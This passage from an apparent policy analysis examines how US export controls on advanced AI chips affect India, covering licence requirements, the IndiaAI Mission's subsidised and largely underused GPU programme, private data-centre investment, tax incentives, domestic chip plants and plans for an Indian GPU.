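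BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. India is not among them. The table shows what the two controls mean for different Indian buyers.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company using chips in India, without Chinese customers | No | Be ready to show the seller who owns the company and who its customers are |
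| Indian data centre renting no more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | No | Keep track of their combined use across linked sites |
| Indian data centre renting more than that | Yes, unless for commercial recommender systems | Get a licence before the chips arrive or their use changes |
| Indian data centre that already rented out more than that before 19 November | Yes, to continue the service | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 |
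| Indian company building a data centre in one of the five listed countries | Yes | Allow time for a licence, even if the same chips could go to India without one |

Indian companies have until 19 January 2027, when the comment period ends, to ask BIS to change these terms. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment, and both matter to any Indian operator that wants international customers.

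BIS kept one important part of the AI Diffusion Rule, its claim to worldwide authority over advanced chips made with American technology. It does not currently use this authority to limit ordinary sales to India, but it could impose a new limit without first expanding that authority. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to show manufacturers that their products fall outside the controls. BIS aims this at designers in places that need licences for AI chips, so India's plan to develop its own GPU should be largely unaffected as long as India does not become one of them.

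### Whether India gains from its neighbours' restrictions

In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, an American policy expert, says the four Southeast Asian countries face curbs because they served as transshipment networks. A Hindi-language article in Patrika (2026) suggested that India had an opportunity to become a global data-centre hub, since Reliance, Adani and Tata were already working on large projects.

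India may win some business this way, but probably less than Patrika hoped. Chinese companies cannot avoid the control on serving them by moving their work from Malaysia to India, because it applies in both places. American cloud companies have little reason to leave the five countries, since they can still send chips to their own data centres there if they meet the reporting requirements. That leaves mainly Asian, European and Middle Eastern companies that would rather build in India than wait for a licence elsewhere.

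India could also lose its advantage, because the US Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. Shah's advice to stop resales like the reported one to Russia is now relevant to keeping India off the list.

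## What became of India's GPU programme, data centres and chip plants

Since the withdrawal, India's public GPU programme has had more trouble finding users than chips. Private companies have announced data centres that would have gone well over the old country limit, though much of this capacity will serve customers abroad. India is also building chip plants, but their output will not replace imported AI chips.

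### How the GPU programme works

Cloud companies approved by the IndiaAI Mission own the GPUs and rent them to government-approved users. For each type of GPU, the lowest bid, which officials call L1, sets the hourly price. The average price was ₹115 per GPU-hour, and the government offered to pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, according to its March 2025 reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

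Most reports give a lower price of about ₹65. The personal website veda.ng, which has compiled the programme's published records, traces this figure to bids for weaker chips such as Nvidia's L4 and Intel's Gaudi 2. It lists the H100 at ₹153 per hour on demand and the newer B200 at ₹323. But ₹65 may also be a rough average after the subsidy, since 60% of ₹115 is ₹69. The same calculation for an H100 gives

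₹153 × 0.6 ≈ ₹92 per GPU-hour,

which is the top of the ₹65 to ₹92 range in Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags*. That is about $0.95, so even the powerful chips are cheap for an approved user.

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* lists who may apply: government-recognised start-ups with AI experience, smaller businesses, public bodies, and researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or a similar record. IndiaAI, which runs the portal, says students can apply too. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days, get automatic approval each month. Larger requests go to a committee.

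Companies training large general-purpose models need far more. According to veda.ng, MediaNama cited the Economic Times in reporting that Sarvam AI's use of 4,096 H100s for six months would cost ₹246.71 crore (a crore is ten million), of which the government would cover ₹98.68 crore. These figures fit the scheme's terms, since the subsidy is 40% and the total is about ₹138 per GPU-hour. In return, the government would get debentures that convert into shares, possibly giving it 1–2% of Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person as saying that companies building such models pay nothing for computing power.

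### How many GPUs there are

The GPU total passed 34,000 on 30 May 2025, according to the government press office PIB's release *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

Later counts disagree. *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, a trade report, gives a total of 62,000 and a long-term goal of 200,000. But Outlook Respawn found that the portal still listed just over 38,000 GPUs in about July 2026. The higher figure is almost exactly 38,231 plus 24,000, so it may include GPUs that the ministry had decided to add but no company had yet supplied. The March figure is safer to use.

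In February, Takshashila Institution described a plan to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia B200s. If the AI Diffusion Rule had survived, this would probably have been the first part of the programme to run into serious trouble. At about 2.3 H100s per B200, 25,000 B200s equal about 57,500 H100s, more than the United States would have licensed for the whole country through 2027. The suppliers would first have needed to become validated end users.

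### How many are in use

Officials call a GPU "onboarded" once a company has committed to supply it. In mid-2025, when the onboarded total was above 34,000, companies had installed only about 17,300, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. An installed GPU may also be idle because the government has not assigned it to anyone or because its user is not running anything on it.

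| Stage | What has happened | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarded | A company has committed to supply the GPU | 38,231 in March 2026 |
| Installed | The company has put it in a data centre | about 17,300 in mid-2025 |
| Assigned | The government has allotted it to a user | 12,638 |
| Used | The user is running work on it | 7,418 |

The last two figures come from veda.ng, which relays an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to suppliers. The letter gave a total of 33,099 committed GPUs, so users had been assigned 38% of them and were using 22%. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) also put use at about a fifth.

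Takshashila Institution gives a higher number, 15,114 GPUs in use by just over 300 users. That is 38% of the roughly 40,000 GPUs it counts on the portal, the same share that the letter gives for assigned GPUs. The institution may therefore have counted every assigned GPU, whether or not it was in use. On either measure, the programme was not using most of the GPUs.

Indian computing capacity was still "severely underutilized" at home in October despite the subsidies, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

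By August, the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs running together would supply that many hours in ten days. The figure probably leaves out the companies training large models, because Sarvam's reported allocation alone is about 18 million GPU-hours. Among these companies, Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and Gnani.AI, BharatGen and Avataar AI have launched models for speech, Indian languages and video.

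### Why so few people use them

telecomlive blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The last of these is easy to underestimate. Even at ₹92 per GPU-hour, a server with eight H100s costs a start-up about ₹537,000 a month, or roughly $5,500.

The Takshashila Institution puts more weight on the paperwork. A subsidy makes GPUs cheap, so the government has to ration them, and the time users lose offsets the money they save. According to veda.ng, MediaNama reported an earlier warning from the institution, in 2025, that the eligibility rules would leave the programme's GPUs underused. The institution would rather the government gave users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, on condition that the users share the resulting models and data.

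Vouchers would help if people want GPUs but cannot get through the application process. Thomas reported in DIGITIMES in February 2025 that Indian start-ups and researchers were struggling to find enough computing power, which is some evidence of this. But if few Indian companies have work that needs a GPU, vouchers would go unused too.

### The government's answer

The government seems to accept that demand is weak. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted a senior official in October as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Three months earlier, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had promised industry leaders more computing capacity, which the ministry called "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

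The official said the government would let suppliers rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand grew. They will need to check who their customers are. Rhodium Group warned that Chinese AI developers would want India's spare capacity, and since November a supplier has needed an American licence to rent the equivalent of more than about 758 H100s to Chinese companies.

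For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government also plans to buy five years of GPU time itself and pass it on to users as they apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average price, the cost would be

10,000 × 24 × 365 × 5 × ₹115 ≈ ₹5,040 crore,

or nearly half the mission's entire budget. Users' payments would bring some of this back, but the government would bear the loss on any hours that nobody wanted.

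It would also have to release money much faster. According to veda.ng, MediaNama reported in April 2026 on how little money IndiaAI had received. The government had told Parliament that IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February, or 3.9% of its budget, almost two years into the five-year programme. ThePrint reported that a parliamentary committee criticised MeitY for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money.

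### Data centres for customers abroad

Private investment is much larger. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion in commitments to Indian AI data centres over the year to October 2026 and expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years. These figures are for money promised rather than spent, and some of the projects will shrink or fail.

Reliance, Yotta and the engineering company Larsen & Toubro (L&T) are relying on Nvidia's chips for their plans, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* reported that Yotta intends to spend $7.5 billion on 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. That is two and a half times as many as the whole public programme has onboarded. L&T plans to build and run gigawatt-scale sites. According to Forrester's *India's AI Infrastructure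 Bet Faces Its First Real Test*, L&T risks problems with power, cooling and construction, while Yotta risks having idle GPUs. The public programme's experience suggests that keeping GPUs busy may be the harder job if Yotta relies on Indian customers.

Amazon and Microsoft have committed tens of billions of dollars to India. MediaNama discussed these commitments in its coverage of the mission's finances, according to veda.ng.

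In February 2026, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman proposed an unusually long tax holiday, until 2047, for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Experts thought it could bring in $70–100 billion, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026's data centre tax holiday could redraw India's digital map* (2026). These companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub* notes that ordinary tax rules still apply to those sales.

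If the foreign company's own affiliate runs the data centre, that affiliate can use a "safe harbour" of 15%, a profit margin that the tax authorities will accept without dispute. So an affiliate that spends ₹1,000 crore running a site would report ₹150 crore of profit in India, and the parent's earnings from customers elsewhere would be exempt. Outlook Business' *AI Booster* says the aim is to make India an export hub for cloud computing.

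Rhodium Group concludes that the new data centres will mainly serve global cloud companies' customers. Many of the chips in India will therefore belong to foreign firms, and Indian start-ups will have no special right to use them. Indian owners such as Yotta and Reliance can favour Indian customers, but they also need enough customers to fill their data centres.

Exporting computing power may still be good business for India, though it creates few jobs. State governments have offered concessions on land, power and duties in return for jobs that Rhodium Group thinks the industry cannot provide. Rhodium expects pressure to revise these deals as people notice the shortfall. A typical project also needs 30 to 40 approvals. Electricity is another problem, despite India's cheap solar power. In the second quarter of 2026, India wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar output because the grid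 could not carry it. That averages 3.7 gigawatts, but it was available only in daylight, and data centres also need power at night.

### Whether the withdrawal caused the investment

There is no evidence that withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule caused any particular investment. Rhodium Group credits the boom to the tax holiday, state concessions and India's low land and construction costs. Reliance had planned Jamnagar and Microsoft had announced $3 billion for India before anyone knew the rule would be withdrawn.

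The withdrawal removed an obstacle. If Yotta's 95,000 GPUs are as powerful as B200s, they equal about 218,000 H100s, more than four times the old country limit. Under the rule, Yotta could have bought them only as a validated end user, and it is uncertain whether the United States would have approved an Indian company in time. American cloud companies would also have had to keep no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in India. Takshashila Institution thought in 2025 that Indian companies could still have found ways to get all the chips they needed, but that the rule would have discouraged future flows of capital and talent. The boom since the withdrawal is consistent with this view, but the withdrawal's effect cannot be separated from that of the tax holiday.

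### What the chip plants make

A search found no MediaNama article on the chip plants. By August 2026, the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (₹1.64 trillion), and three had begun commercial production, according to ANI. More than half of the money is for Tata Electronics' plant in Gujarat, which TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* lists at ₹91,526 crore. Most of the first ten projects package and test chips, connecting and enclosing pieces of silicon that usually come from factories elsewhere. Another will make silicon carbide chips for power equipment.

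Tata and its Taiwanese partner, Powerchip, designed the Gujarat plant for processes from 28 to 110 nanometres. These numbers are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Cars, appliances, displays and telecoms equipment use many chips from these older generations, so the plant could do well without making AI chips.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, and the chip has 80 billion transistors. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, had 8 billion on a chip about three-quarters the size. Tata could in principle make a GPU, but matching one H100 would take many more chips and much more electricity. An H100 also needs stacks of very fast memory and special packaging to connect them, and India would have to import or develop both. *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with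 Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, from the government's Digital India, says that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country".

### An Indian GPU by about 2028

Designing a GPU is more realistic for India than manufacturing an advanced one. In March 2025, Vaishnaw hoped India would have a globally competitive GPU in three to four years, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions*. He had estimated three to five years at Davos two months earlier. In a November 2026 interview, S. Krishnan of MeitY gave a two-year target for homegrown GPUs, which is part of the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*.

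All these estimates allow for a GPU in 2028, so the target has not slipped, but less time remains to meet it. Two days after Krishnan's interview, Vaishnaw said officials were still finalising the roadmap, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. A first design is possible by late 2028, but it is unlikely to compete with Nvidia's chips of that year, because Nvidia will have improved its chips by then and developers will have to adapt their software to the Indian one. A powerful version would also need a foreign factory, so the American export rules would matter again.

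### Building or buying

The Carnegie Endowment's July 2026 argument for building at home starts from the risk that foreign suppliers will one day be unable or unwilling to sell. The AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models make that risk hard to dismiss. Both came from the United States, which calls India a strategic partner, and neither was a response to anything India had done.

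Vaishnaw's stated priority is closer to the opposite view. He told reporters in November that India was "very focused" on becoming the world's application capital, especially in agriculture, healthcare and education, according to Open Magazine. This suits India's IT companies, which already install and adapt software for businesses around the world. Rhodium Group thinks these companies could take American AI into markets that American firms struggle to reach, and that India will want reliable access to the best models in return. On that view, India can protect its access by being useful to American suppliers, but the arrangement is only as dependable as American policy, which has changed several times since January 2025.

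Sahdev objects to the mission's spending on different grounds. More than 40% of its budget goes to computing power, which gets cheaper every year regardless of what India does, and a GPU has little value left after about eight years. He would spend the money on data in India's many languages, which foreign companies are unlikely to collect as well as India could. AIKosh, the mission's platform for datasets and models, gets ₹199.55 crore, or about 2% of the budget. More data would also create privacy problems. According to veda.ng, MediaNama noted that MeitY had not published a procedure for removing personal details from public datasets.

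The idle GPUs support Sahdev's view that India has put too much into chips relative to everything else. But falling prices do not resolve Carnegie's concern, because they do not help a country that cannot get permission to import chips.

India's chip plants will not protect its AI companies from a new American limit either, at least this decade, though they may be worth building for the car and electronics industries. Models are a better place to start. Rhodium Group reports that Indian efforts to build leading models from scratch have run into difficulties and that Chinese models are attractive as a base. An Indian company can download an open model, train it further on Indian data and run it on GPUs already in the country, which an import limit would not take away. By the Economic Times figures, more than 25,000 of the programme's committed GPUs were not in use, so India could do much more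 of this before needing more chips.
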